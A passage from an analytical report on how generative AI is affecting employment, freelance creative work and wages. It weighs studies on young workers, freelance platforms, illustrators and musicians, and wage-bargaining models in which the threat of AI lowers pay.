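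The ADP data do not show a wave of layoffs either, since workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite California unemployment insurance claims that suggest higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees. Announced job cuts also don't count slower hiring, which accounts for most of the gap among young workers.

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, pointed out that the companies blaming AI for job cuts in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. Inland News Today quotes him as saying that they were tying AI to long-term plans for how work gets done. If those plans are real, the number of ordinary office jobs outside the technology industry should start to fall over the next few years.

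### Why national figures show so little

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Payrolls fell by 6,000 that month and hiring stalled, according to Human Resources Director's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The month was weak, but the job losses were far too small to count as mass displacement.

If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should shrink as a share of employment. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab looked for such shifts across the whole workforce and reported in a Brookings article that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later update found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The mix was changing only slightly faster than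 it did when computers and the internet spread.

These findings are compatible with the Canaries study because the affected group is small. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in its sample in November 2022. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, which comes to 4.2% of all workers. The gap between 10% growth and an 11% fall is 21 points, and 21% of 4.2% is 0.9%. So even if AI caused the entire gap, and nobody affected found other work, it would have removed less than 1% of jobs in the sample over three and a half years.

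Many of the people affected would not count as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. In March 2026 they reported no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, compared with workers whose jobs had no measured AI use. Their method would probably detect a difference of about one percentage point. But they also found that people aged 22 to 25 were starting new jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate, though this result was only just statistically significant. They found no such drop for people over 25. A young person who doesn't get hired may stay in an old job, take a different one or go back to university, and none of these raises the unemployment rate.

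Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR. Much of this may come from a low-hire, low-fire labour market, in which employers keep their staff but take on few new people. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, favours this explanation for the shortage of entry-level jobs, according to Fortune (2026). Such a market hurts people looking for their first job whether or not AI can do that job. But it cannot easily explain why young people did so much worse in occupations exposed to AI than in others, unless employers cut hiring more in those occupations for reasons unrelated to AI.

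The economists Rodgers and Kassens also describe a low-hire, low-fire market, but they attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for the skills that AI jobs need, according to Higher Ed Dive. By their account, some young people lose out because employers ask more of beginners, rather than because AI is doing beginners' work.

### Young workers first

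Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply, while employment of developers over about 35 has grown. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds much the same among customer service representatives. If AI is behind much of this, it is displacing workers in stages, and so far their age has mattered more than their occupation.

One likely reason is that beginners do more of the work AI is good at. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish between knowledge people can learn from textbooks or written procedures and knowledge that comes with practice. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, while employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on practice. A junior lawyer who reviews documents is easier to replace than a partner who knows which clause the other side will fight over. Experience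 seems to protect people without degrees less. In occupations with few graduates, workers up to age 30 also did worse where AI exposure was higher.

The people who have lost out are also hard to identify. Unlike a laid-off worker, who knows which employer let her go, a graduate who sends out 80 applications can't tell whether she was turned down because of AI, interest rates or a stronger candidate.

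There are faint signs that the effect is spreading to workers in their late twenties and early thirties. In its October 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported muted evidence of similar patterns up to age 34. In the ADP sample that begins in 2021, employment growth among 26- to 30-year-olds was 7.4 points lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed.

This does not necessarily mean that AI has started to replace more experienced people. If firms hired fewer 23-year-old developers in 2023, there will be fewer 26-year-old developers in 2026, so a gap that opened at the entry level will move up through the age groups even if employers treat everyone else as before. It could eventually leave firms short of experienced staff, which would strengthen the position of those who remain. If AI were replacing experienced workers, they would be leaving or losing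 their jobs at a higher rate in exposed occupations than in others. Between 2022 and June 2026, the rate at which workers left or lost their jobs fell in every age group.

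## Whether AI is displacing creative workers

Freelance writers, translators and illustrators have lost work to AI, and studies of online freelance platforms measure the loss fairly well. The evidence on voice actors, screen performers and musicians is much weaker. Most of it is either people's accounts of their own careers or totals for whole industries, which also reflect those industries' many other problems.

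Payroll records like those in the Canaries study miss much of AI's effect on creative workers because many of them are freelancers. An illustrator whose client starts using Midjourney, an AI image generator, loses a commission or accepts a lower fee for the next one, but she may still call herself an illustrator for years.

Such changes show up sooner on platforms like Upwork, where clients hire freelancers for short, mostly remote projects. As Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out, a salaried job also includes meetings, emails and dealing with clients, so an employer still needs the person when AI can do one part of the job. A client who hired a freelancer only to produce a text no longer needs the freelancer once AI can write it. The market is also large. *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (Stephany, 2026) cites estimates of 154 to 435 million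 online gig workers worldwide in 2023.

### Early results from freelance platforms

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared changes in jobs and earnings in the occupations whose work ChatGPT could most easily do, such as copy-editing and proofreading, with changes over the same months in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2% relative to those in the less affected occupations. The declines were almost the same for designers and artists (2.1% and 5.2%) after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

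The average freelancer in the study earned about $200 a month on the platform, so a 5.2% loss is roughly $10 a month. The data end five months after ChatGPT appeared, when the losses were still growing. They also leave out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. But some freelancers may have replaced the lost income with work outside Upwork, which the data don't cover.

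In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) counted job posts on a large freelancing platform. The published version reports that posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell 17% after the image generators arrived. Posts for writing fell the most, by 30%, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

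Job posts can fall by 21% while jobs per freelancer fall by only 2%, because jobs per freelancer also depends on how many freelancers remain. Suppose 100 freelancers share 100 jobs, and a year later 85 freelancers share 79. Total jobs have fallen by 21%, but jobs per freelancer have fallen by only 7%. The review describes something like this in writing and translation, where the number of active freelancers shrank after ChatGPT's release, but demand shrank faster.

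Hui and colleagues also found that experience did not protect freelancers. If anything, those with the best records lost more, whereas experienced employees in the payroll data have mostly kept their jobs. In their Brookings article, the same economists suggest that AI lets cheaper freelancers produce work close to the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation. Employers may also keep senior employees because they supervise others and know how the firm works, while a client on Upwork is usually paying for a finished text.

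### Copywriters and translators

Demand for copywriters has kept falling. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients ask for on Upwork. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which would probably both rather report that AI changes freelance work than that it destroys it. Even so, they found that job listings for content writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, fell more than twice as fast as Upwork listings overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Content writing also makes up about three times as large a share of ChatGPT use as it did of Upwork listings at the start of that period.

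The table uses their figures for the following year. It shows each category's share of all Upwork posts and the relative change, calculated from the two shares.

| Type of work | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
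| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

A category's share can fall because other categories grow, so the table does not show how many commissions disappeared. ChatGPT use also does not predict demand very well. The expected pattern is that work people often do with ChatGPT loses share and other work gains it. Of the 63 kinds of work that Chin and colleagues compared, 43 fit this pattern, and roughly half would fit by chance. Fourteen of the other 20 lost share even though people used ChatGPT relatively little for them, so something else must have reduced demand there.

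Translators have competed with machines for much longer, which makes their case more informative. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared US local labour markets where people used Google Translate more with those where they used it less. For each percentage-point rise in machine translation use, translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. The profession still grew, but they estimate that the US would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation.

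Chatbots seem to have hurt freelance translators more. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) estimate that demand for writing and translation on freelance platforms fell 20% to 50% relative to trend. The losses were largest for short jobs, according to the summary of their work in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). A short job is often a single text that needs little discussion, so a client loses little by giving it to a machine.

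Translators' own accounts also suggest that AI is reducing their work. When Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024, 36% of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. But only 787 people across all professions replied, and those with complaints were probably more likely to do so.

### Illustrators

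In a 2026 survey by the UK's Association of Illustrators, 46% of 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. Of those who knew they had lost work and could estimate the cost, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the previous 12 months, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. These figures come from a Chinese newspaper's account of the survey, 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026).

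Those who still get commissions often get worse ones. Clients had pressed 31% of respondents to accept lower fees and 27% to deliver sooner. They had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw AI-generated images, which is much like revising a machine translation.

The 46% is hard to generalise because of how the Association of Illustrators recruited respondents. Its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, was an open link that it asked people to share with colleagues. The association mentioned reduced fees and imitation of artists' styles before the first question, and said the answers would support its campaigning. It also asked illustrators unaffected by AI to reply, but they had less reason to do so. Part of the rise since 2025 may reflect different people answering. The association warned against blaming AI for everything, since illustrators also face a weak economy and years of tight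 creative budgets.

The share of workers who report losing work to AI also doesn't show whether their profession earns less. About 600 of the 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers answered a survey, and 58% of them said they had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The average reported loss was £34,900, up from £14,400 a year earlier, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. Yet respondents also reported that their incomes had risen by 10%, which could have happened if they found other work or raised their prices.

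Illustrators' earnings are also mixed. Median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the US and Britain and fell for part-timers, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025). The full-time median can rise without anyone earning more if full-timers who lose commissions take a second job and become part-timers, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that established illustrators are safe.

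Behaviour on Pixiv, a Japanese platform for anime- and manga-style art, is better evidence than recollection. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied artists there who did not adopt AI as their main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators uploaded significantly less, and viewers bookmarked their pictures less often. Uploads fell most among illustrators who drew characters that also appeared in many AI images. Comic artists were less affected, since a comic needs the same style from one panel to the next, which was difficult to produce with AI. Uploads don't measure income, but an artist who loses viewers also loses potential customers.

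In April 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that illustration jobs in China's games industry had fallen by about 70% in a year. This dramatic figure deserves less weight than the others on illustrators, because it was the estimate of one recruiter in Hangzhou, who blamed regulation and the slowing economy as well as AI. It is a useful sign of how bad things looked to someone in the trade, but it does not measure AI's effect.

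Graphic designers in poorer countries often compete for the same online commissions. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 16 of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers said that AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people, and 13 of those 16 used it themselves. One of them, Mostafizur Rahman, said that AI could make a logo in 15 minutes, a job that used to take three to five days. Thirty interviews can't establish how common this is, but they help explain why freelancers adopt a tool they expect to lose work to. It makes them faster, and refusing it would not stop their clients or competitors from using it.

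### The illustrators who waited

Park and Tegmark cite the illustrators of 2022 and 2023 as people who saw a threat coming but did not act together. In mid-2022, AI images were promising but visibly flawed. Some artists wanted to fight immediately, while others thought the danger was overblown, partly because critics of AI hype kept pointing out the flaws. Park and Tegmark show a Midjourney image from July 2022 beside a much better one from July 2023. By then, they argue, AI had taken away many artists' income indefinitely, and those who had waited had missed their chance to resist.

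The evidence for the split is a handful of social media posts. In December 2022 the artist DM Hemlock wrote that artists they respected were on both sides, so the disagreement was real, but the posts can't show how many people waited. Hemlock also doubted that people could change the outcome. Someone who thinks resistance is futile may stay passive even when aware of the threat, so better warnings would not help much.

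The job-post data suggest that waiting was even riskier than Park and Tegmark imply. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that demand for image work began to decline steadily after image generators appeared in mid-2022. It adds that a crisis in the games industry may have contributed. If AI caused much of the decline, image generators were reducing demand before they reached their 2023 quality. But Park and Tegmark exaggerate when they call the 2023 models arguably a "complete automation threat" for digital artists. The early studies found 17% fewer posts for image creation and 5.2% lower earnings, and clients were still posting illustration jobs on Upwork in 2026.

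### Voice actors and screen performers

The US film and television industry has lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of its workforce, according to Politano's *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026). That is about half of all jobs lost in American creative industries in that time. It is the best available figure for screen work, but a poor measure of AI's effect on actors because it also counts camera crews, editors and office staff. Other possible causes of the losses include studio mergers, production moving abroad and audiences spending more time on social media.

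AI's effect is hard to isolate because media companies rarely disclose how they use it. They fear a public backlash and may weaken their copyright claims if they admit that a machine made the work. Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows. Displacement by AI could explain this pattern, but we would expect much the same if viewers were leaving films and magazines for videos made by other people.

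None of these numbers are specific to voice actors, even though synthetic speech is an obvious substitute for narration and minor roles in games. A client with a copy of an actor's voice can produce new lines without booking another session, so the loss would show up in the number of sessions and the fees paid for them. Hollywood performers have therefore bargained over consent to digital copies and pay for their use.

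Five British creators' organisations published a joint report drawing on evidence from more than 10,000 people in illustration, writing, music, photography and performance. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* summarises their finding that jobs are disappearing and clients are cancelling commissions. The evidence may be biased, because the organisations published the report to call for urgent action on AI and a large sample does not correct for who chose to take part.

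### Music: many tracks, few listeners

In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer said in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025 up to 85% of streams of such tracks were fraudulent, which usually means that someone used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. If 85% were still fraudulent in 2026, genuine listening to AI music would be 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

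Judging displacement by the number of tracks would therefore greatly overestimate it. Even if Deezer paid for every AI stream at the ordinary rate, human musicians would lose about 1–3% of the royalties. That figure is low partly because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. AI tracks could take a larger share of royalties on a service that promoted them.

Streaming data also leave out the musicians most at risk. A composer who writes background music for adverts loses a commission when the agency generates a tune instead, and that tune may never appear on Deezer. Performers with an audience are better protected. As Politano describes, the internet had already reduced income from recordings, so concerts and merchandise provide a growing share of what artists earn. AI can't easily replace a concert.

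### Where clients still pay people

Video and animation's share of Upwork's posts rose more in the year to mid-2026 than that of any other creative category. Chin and colleagues suggest that clients still need someone to deliver a finished product with specialised tools. This is consistent with findings that AI agents have failed at complete freelance projects, though the agents are improving. Freelancers also get work that involves using AI. Fixed-price projects involving AI have budgets about 52% higher than others of the same type posted in the same month. But earlier Upwork research cited by Chin and colleagues found that small jobs consisting mainly of running an AI tool were becoming more common and paying less.

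Evidence on employed creative workers shows less harm than the platform studies do. *Creative work in the age of generative AI* reports no strong negative effect in early labour market data, and finds that exposure to AI is associated more with changes in hours than with changes in earnings. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that US job postings for creative professionals rose between two samples taken six months apart. Adobe sells AI tools to creative professionals, and the rise could reflect the season or the wider economy. Still, both results are a reason not to assume that all creative workers have fared as badly as freelance copywriters.

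Some clients now want work that is visibly human. The illustrator Nikki Scioscia went back to pencil and ink for a business that wanted its customers to see that a person had made the pictures, according to Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*. *The Market for Imperfection* describes illustrators and agencies that did well in 2025, partly because AI images had become so common.

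McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, cite experiments in which people valued the same picture more highly when they believed a human had made it, and auctions in which even slight AI involvement sharply lowered an artwork's value. Human work already sells at a premium in some markets, such as crafts and luxury goods. There is less evidence of a premium in markets full of AI work. McGurk and Khachaturov treat Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI-generated submissions, as an early sign that a separate market for human art is forming, but not yet as evidence of a lasting price premium. The premium would also depend on buyers being able to verify who made the work, and they doubt that such a market could support everyone who loses ordinary commissions.

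## Whether workers' bargaining power falls before their jobs go

Almost a third of the illustrators in the 2026 British survey said clients had pressed them to accept lower fees. They still had the commissions, but their clients could now use AI instead. If employees are in the same position, their pay could fall well before their jobs disappear.

### How a threat lowers pay

The split that set the translator's fee can be written as a formula for any negotiated wage:

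w = b + s(v − b)

Here b is the worker's fallback, v is the most the employer would pay to have her do the job, and s is her share of the gap between b and v. Economists usually call this share β, but it is unrelated to the β that measures exposure to AI.

Suppose a worker could earn 40 elsewhere and her employer would pay up to 100. If they split the gap equally, she earns 70. AI then becomes able to do the job for 60, so the employer would no longer pay her more than that. Her wage falls to 50, even though the employer hasn't dismissed anyone or bought any AI.

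| Situation | Her fallback (b) | Most the employer would pay (v) | Her wage (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI can do the job | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| AI can do it for 80 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| AI can do it for 60 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| AI can do it for 60, and other employers have it too | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| AI can do it for 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the last row, the employer's best offer is only as good as the worker's fallback, so they have nothing left to bargain over. If AI gets any cheaper, that offer will be worse than her fallback, and the job will end.

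An employer's threat to replace workers with AI only works if the workers believe it. The cost of using AI includes checking its work, fixing its mistakes and reorganising the office around it. A worker who overlooks these costs or overestimates AI may accept a pay cut to save a job that was never at risk. Many workers seem worried. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,005 US employees in which half said they were resisting new AI tools, and 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason for holding back.

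Bargaining models differ on how cheap AI must be before it lowers wages. In the formula, AI that costs 80 cuts the wage from 70 to 60, even though the worker was already cheaper than the AI. In another standard model, an employer's alternative affects the wage only if it beats the current deal, which here means AI must cost less than 70. AI at 80 then changes nothing, and AI at 60 cuts her wage to 60 rather than 50. In both models, her pay falls before she loses her job.

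Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built this kind of threat into a model of the US business cycle. Firms in their model can automate a position they have not filled, so they lose less when a negotiation fails. The threat is strongest in booms, when workers would otherwise win the largest raises. Leduc and Liu argue that this helps explain why US wages move so little over the business cycle while unemployment moves so much. They estimated the model from US data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity. They inferred the amount of automation instead of measuring it, so their results show that the mechanism is plausible but do not show that employers are using AI this way.

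Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that firms have most reason to automate jobs that pay more than the worker could get elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract or because the firm pays extra to keep good staff. Suppose two people do equally valuable work and could each earn 70 elsewhere, but one earns 72 and the other 90. If AI costs 80, the firm saves money only by replacing the second. The firm saves 10, but she loses 20, and the replacement is wasteful because she would have done the work for less than the AI costs. If she can renegotiate, she will accept a little under 80 and keep the job. Either way, the people who had bargained most successfully have the most to lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo found signs of such losses in US data from 1980 to 2016, well before today's AI chatbots.

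### Lower starting pay and fewer moves

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) is the closest test of this idea for generative AI. It compares occupations with high and low AI exposure ratings, before and after ChatGPT's release, in US industries that rely on office work, such as information, finance and professional services.

The data come from two sources. The first is the government's survey of wages by occupation and industry, from 2018 to 2025. The second is a database of online CVs and job advertisements compiled by the company Revelio. This database runs to June 2026 and allows occupations to be compared within the same firm and year. The table shows how occupations near the top of the exposure range (the 90th percentile) changed relative to those near the bottom (the 10th).

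| Outcome | Source | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, 2025 | Government survey | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay, 2026 | Revelio | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, 2026 | Revelio | −10.8% |
| Moves straight to another job, average since 2023 | Revelio | −28.8% |
| Moves into lasting non-employment, average since 2023 | Revelio | No clear change |
| Employment, 2023–2025 | Government survey | No clear change |

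This is roughly what the formula predicts if fallbacks have worsened. About 10% of workers a year used to move straight to another employer, and the relative decline is 2.8 percentage points. Such moves are one of the main ways people get raises, either by taking the new job or by using the offer to negotiate with their current employer.

Azar and colleagues also measured how strongly pay affects whether people leave. In the most exposed fifth of the range, paying 1% less used to raise departures by about 5%, but after ChatGPT's release it raised them by only about 3%. A standard formula converts this into the gap between what a worker is worth to the firm and what she earns, as a share of her pay:

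gap = 1 / (2 × percentage rise in departures for a 1% pay cut)

With the exact figures, 5.158 and 2.947, the gap grows from 9.7% to 17.0% of pay. A worker worth $117 to the firm would have earned about $107 before and would earn $100 now. Azar and colleagues present this as an illustration, because the formula leaves out bargaining and fairness norms. The gap also grew in the least exposed fifth, by 38% compared with 75% in the most exposed, so some of the change may be unrelated to AI.

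The pay losses depend more on rank than on age. By 2026 the relative decline in starting pay was 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no clear effect for senior ones. Among juniors, the largest estimated decline was for people over 40. Employment studies that look only at age would miss these people.

The government survey gives weaker support than the table suggests. The average effect since 2023 is 4.6%, but it falls to about 1.3% without the statistical weights that make exposed and unexposed occupations more comparable. The gap also narrowed between 2024 and 2025, while AI was improving. The Revelio results are more robust, holding for both advertised pay, which Revelio records directly, and starting pay, which it partly estimates. They hold even between variants of the same occupation within one firm.

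None of this proves that employers used AI as a threat. Azar and colleagues measured exposure to AI, not adoption, and firms may need less of the work that AI can do. Starting pay fell even in groups of jobs where no worker listed AI skills on a professional profile, which is consistent with such a threat, though it fell less than half as much as in groups where some workers did. But people can use AI at work without listing it.

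### Slok's argument about pay

Torsten Slok of Apollo argues that firms are taking AI's gains by holding down pay rather than cutting staff. This is a recent change of view, as Lichtenberg reports that in April 2026 Slok still saw no sign of AI in national economic data.

The evidence comes from Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), which the investment firm published in July. September headlines such as Hale's *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth* (2026) seem to be based on the same study, so they do not add a second finding. Edlich and Slok matched government wage data for 321 occupations with records of how people use Claude. They defined an occupation as highly exposed if people had used Claude for at least half its tasks, weighted by importance. After 2023, real pay in these occupations grew 6.7 percentage points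 less than in the others, with no clear difference in employment.

Only 11 occupations passed that threshold. Lowering it to 40% cuts the effect from 6.7% to 1.9%, and raising it to 60% cuts the effect to 1.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Edlich and Slok call the result robust and write that 6.7% lies between the other two estimates, but 6.7% is more than three times as large as either.

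The list of occupations also raises doubts. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay rose in four of the 11 highly exposed occupations, including customer service representatives, who make up almost half of highly exposed workers. On a simple average, real pay fell 0.9% in the 11 and rose 0.4% in the other 310. That gap of 1.3 points is far smaller than the 6.7-point gap. The larger figure includes 2025 and uses the 2015 to 2022 average as its baseline, so it may partly reflect pay trends that began before ChatGPT.

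Other economists were cautious too. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute thought the sample was too small to be persuasive, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story. He added that cheaper software could leave firms with more to spend on other workers, in which case exposed occupations would fall behind partly because pay elsewhere had risen. Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly affected pay in any industry or group. But he expected AI to affect US wages more than employment, because the country's labour market is flexible and its safety net is weak.

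The claim that jobs have held up is easier to support. New unemployment claims stayed below 200,000 a week for two straight weeks in September. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, described layoffs as even lower than in the first half of the year.

Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned in October that AI was limiting workers' bargaining power over wages, according to iTnews' *AI limiting workers' wage bargaining power*. WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) describes the warning as a forecast that greater use of AI in European firms will weaken workers' position and hold back their pay. Lane had been more open to good outcomes in a July speech published by the ECB, saying that technology that lets the same workers produce more raises their income, by an amount that depends on their bargaining power and on institutions. The October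 warning deserves attention because the bank follows wages closely when it sets interest rates, but it is an expert's judgment rather than another measurement of AI's effect.

### Can the data sets be reconciled?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in ADP payroll records that base pay had barely diverged between occupations more and less exposed to AI. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT came out. The Dallas Fed reported that average weekly pay in computer systems design had risen 16.7% since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, but it found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations.

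The studies disagree partly because they measure different people's pay. Employers rarely cut current employees' salaries, but they can easily offer new hires less. If 15% of an occupation's workers started in the past year and earn 10% less than they otherwise would have, average pay is only 1.5% lower. The ADP figures cover everyone on the payroll, so they could barely change even if starting pay fell substantially.

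Average pay can also rise because firms hire fewer beginners. Suppose a firm has ten juniors on $60,000 and ten seniors on $120,000. If three juniors leave and are not replaced, average pay rises by about 6%, even though nobody has had a raise. This could explain some of the increase in computer systems design, where employers have hired fewer young people. It explains less of the ADP result, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at pay within age groups.

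The government survey is harder to reconcile with the payroll records, since it also covers existing staff. A relative fall of 4.9% in median pay should be visible in ADP's data too, unless it is confined to the office industries that Azar and colleagues studied. The discrepancy may come from the survey, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines about three years of responses into each annual figure and cautions that the results are not well suited to comparisons over time. Azar and colleagues made such comparisons, as did Edlich and Slok.

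The data sets consistently show less movement between jobs. Azar and colleagues found that people in exposed occupations had become less likely to leave their employer, and separation rates have also fallen in the ADP records. The most plausible reading is that new hires in exposed office jobs get worse offers than they otherwise would. The evidence that existing staff have lost pay is weak.

### The labour share

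Workers' pay and benefits made up 52.8% of output in the US non-farm business sector in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Real wages and salaries fell by 0.4% in the year to June.

AI can't explain most of the decline in the labour share. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, cite figures showing that it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. These may not be directly comparable with the 2026 figure, because statisticians measure the share in several ways, but the fall began decades before ChatGPT. Researchers have blamed earlier automation, globalisation, the growth of dominant firms and weaker unions.

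A falling labour share also doesn't necessarily lower pay. The average hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If an hour of work produces $100 and workers get 60%, they earn $60. If automation cuts their share to 57%, they still earn more per hour as long as output per hour rises above about $105.

Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling capital and labour doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. They estimate that the actual share is above this level in all 12 rich countries they studied, which implies that further automation would raise average pay. For the US, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share raises wages by 2.4%. In the example, the fall from 60% to 57% would raise the wage to about $68. This would require output per hour to rise by 19%, which is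 a very large gain from a three-point fall in the labour share.

The estimate also depends on the units used for capital. In the simplest version of their model, a 1% fall in the labour share λ changes wages by about λ ln(k) − 1 per cent, where k is capital per hour of work. With λ = 0.6 and k = $250, the formula gives a 2.3% rise in wages. If we write the same capital as 0.25 thousand dollars, it gives a 1.8% fall. A real effect can't depend on the choice of units, so I would put little weight on the 2.4%. The general point that wages can rise as the labour share falls still stands.

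Autor and Kausik also make an exception for cases where the labour share falls because firms use their market power to take more of what workers produce. They expect wages to fall in those cases, with no gain in output to compensate. Some occupations could also lose out even if average pay rose. David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two kinds of clerk over 40 years of computerisation, as 凤凰网科技 describes. The number of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%, whereas the number of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their pay fell by 13%. Pay can rise when machines take over the routine part of a job and leave the part that needs expertise, and fall when they make the job easier for newcomers to learn.

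### Technology or policy?

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argue that slow wage growth in the US was caused mainly by deliberate policy decisions that shifted power to employers. These included letting the federal minimum wage lose value and allowing unions to decline. Bivens and Zipperer think talk of technology distracts from these causes, and that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

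This may well be right about the past few decades, since the labour share was falling and pay was growing slowly long before generative AI. But it is a weaker explanation for the recent pattern that Azar and colleagues found. A low minimum wage or a labour law unfavourable to workers affects both exposed and unexposed occupations, so it would not by itself make their starting pay diverge within the same firm just after ChatGPT appeared. Policy could still explain why workers with fewer outside offers have so little else to protect their pay.

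In the wage formula, AI lowers v, while unions can raise s and unemployment benefits can raise b. When AI can do a worker's job for 60 and her fallback is 40, raising her share of the gap between v and b from a half to three-quarters raises her wage from 50 to 55. When AI can do the job for 40, her share makes no difference because the gap has closed. Raising her fallback to 50 would still protect her income at that point, but it would also give the employer a reason to automate sooner, once AI costs less than 50 rather than 40. Bivens and Zipperer's remedy therefore works best while people still do the job better or more cheaply than AI. After that, workers would need some control over whether the employer may replace them.

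### Early signs to watch

The pay of new hires should change first. It is useful to compare people starting at the same rank in occupations more and less exposed to AI, because average pay can rise when firms stop hiring juniors. Advertised pay is available quickly, but employers may pay more or less than they advertise.

Quit rates show whether people think they can do better elsewhere. A fall across the whole economy is weak evidence about AI, since people also stay in their jobs when interest rates are high or a recession seems likely. A larger fall in occupations exposed to AI, together with fewer direct moves to other employers, would be stronger evidence. If quits in those occupations recovered while AI kept improving, the case for a lasting loss of bargaining power would be weaker.

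The raise people get when they change jobs is the closest measure of their fallback. Suppose people who switch employers usually gain 8% while those who stay get 4%. If the switchers' gain fell to 4% only in occupations exposed to AI, workers there could no longer put much pressure on their current employer with an outside offer. The comparison has to allow for who switches, because the people who still change jobs in a weak market may be unusually sought after.

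Contracts can reveal losses that wage statistics miss. A freelancer may agree to unlimited revisions for the same fee, and a union may accept smaller raises in return for the company's promise not to replace union members with AI. Employment would be stable in both cases, even though the workers had given something up to keep their work.

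## Why competing firms automate more than suits them jointly

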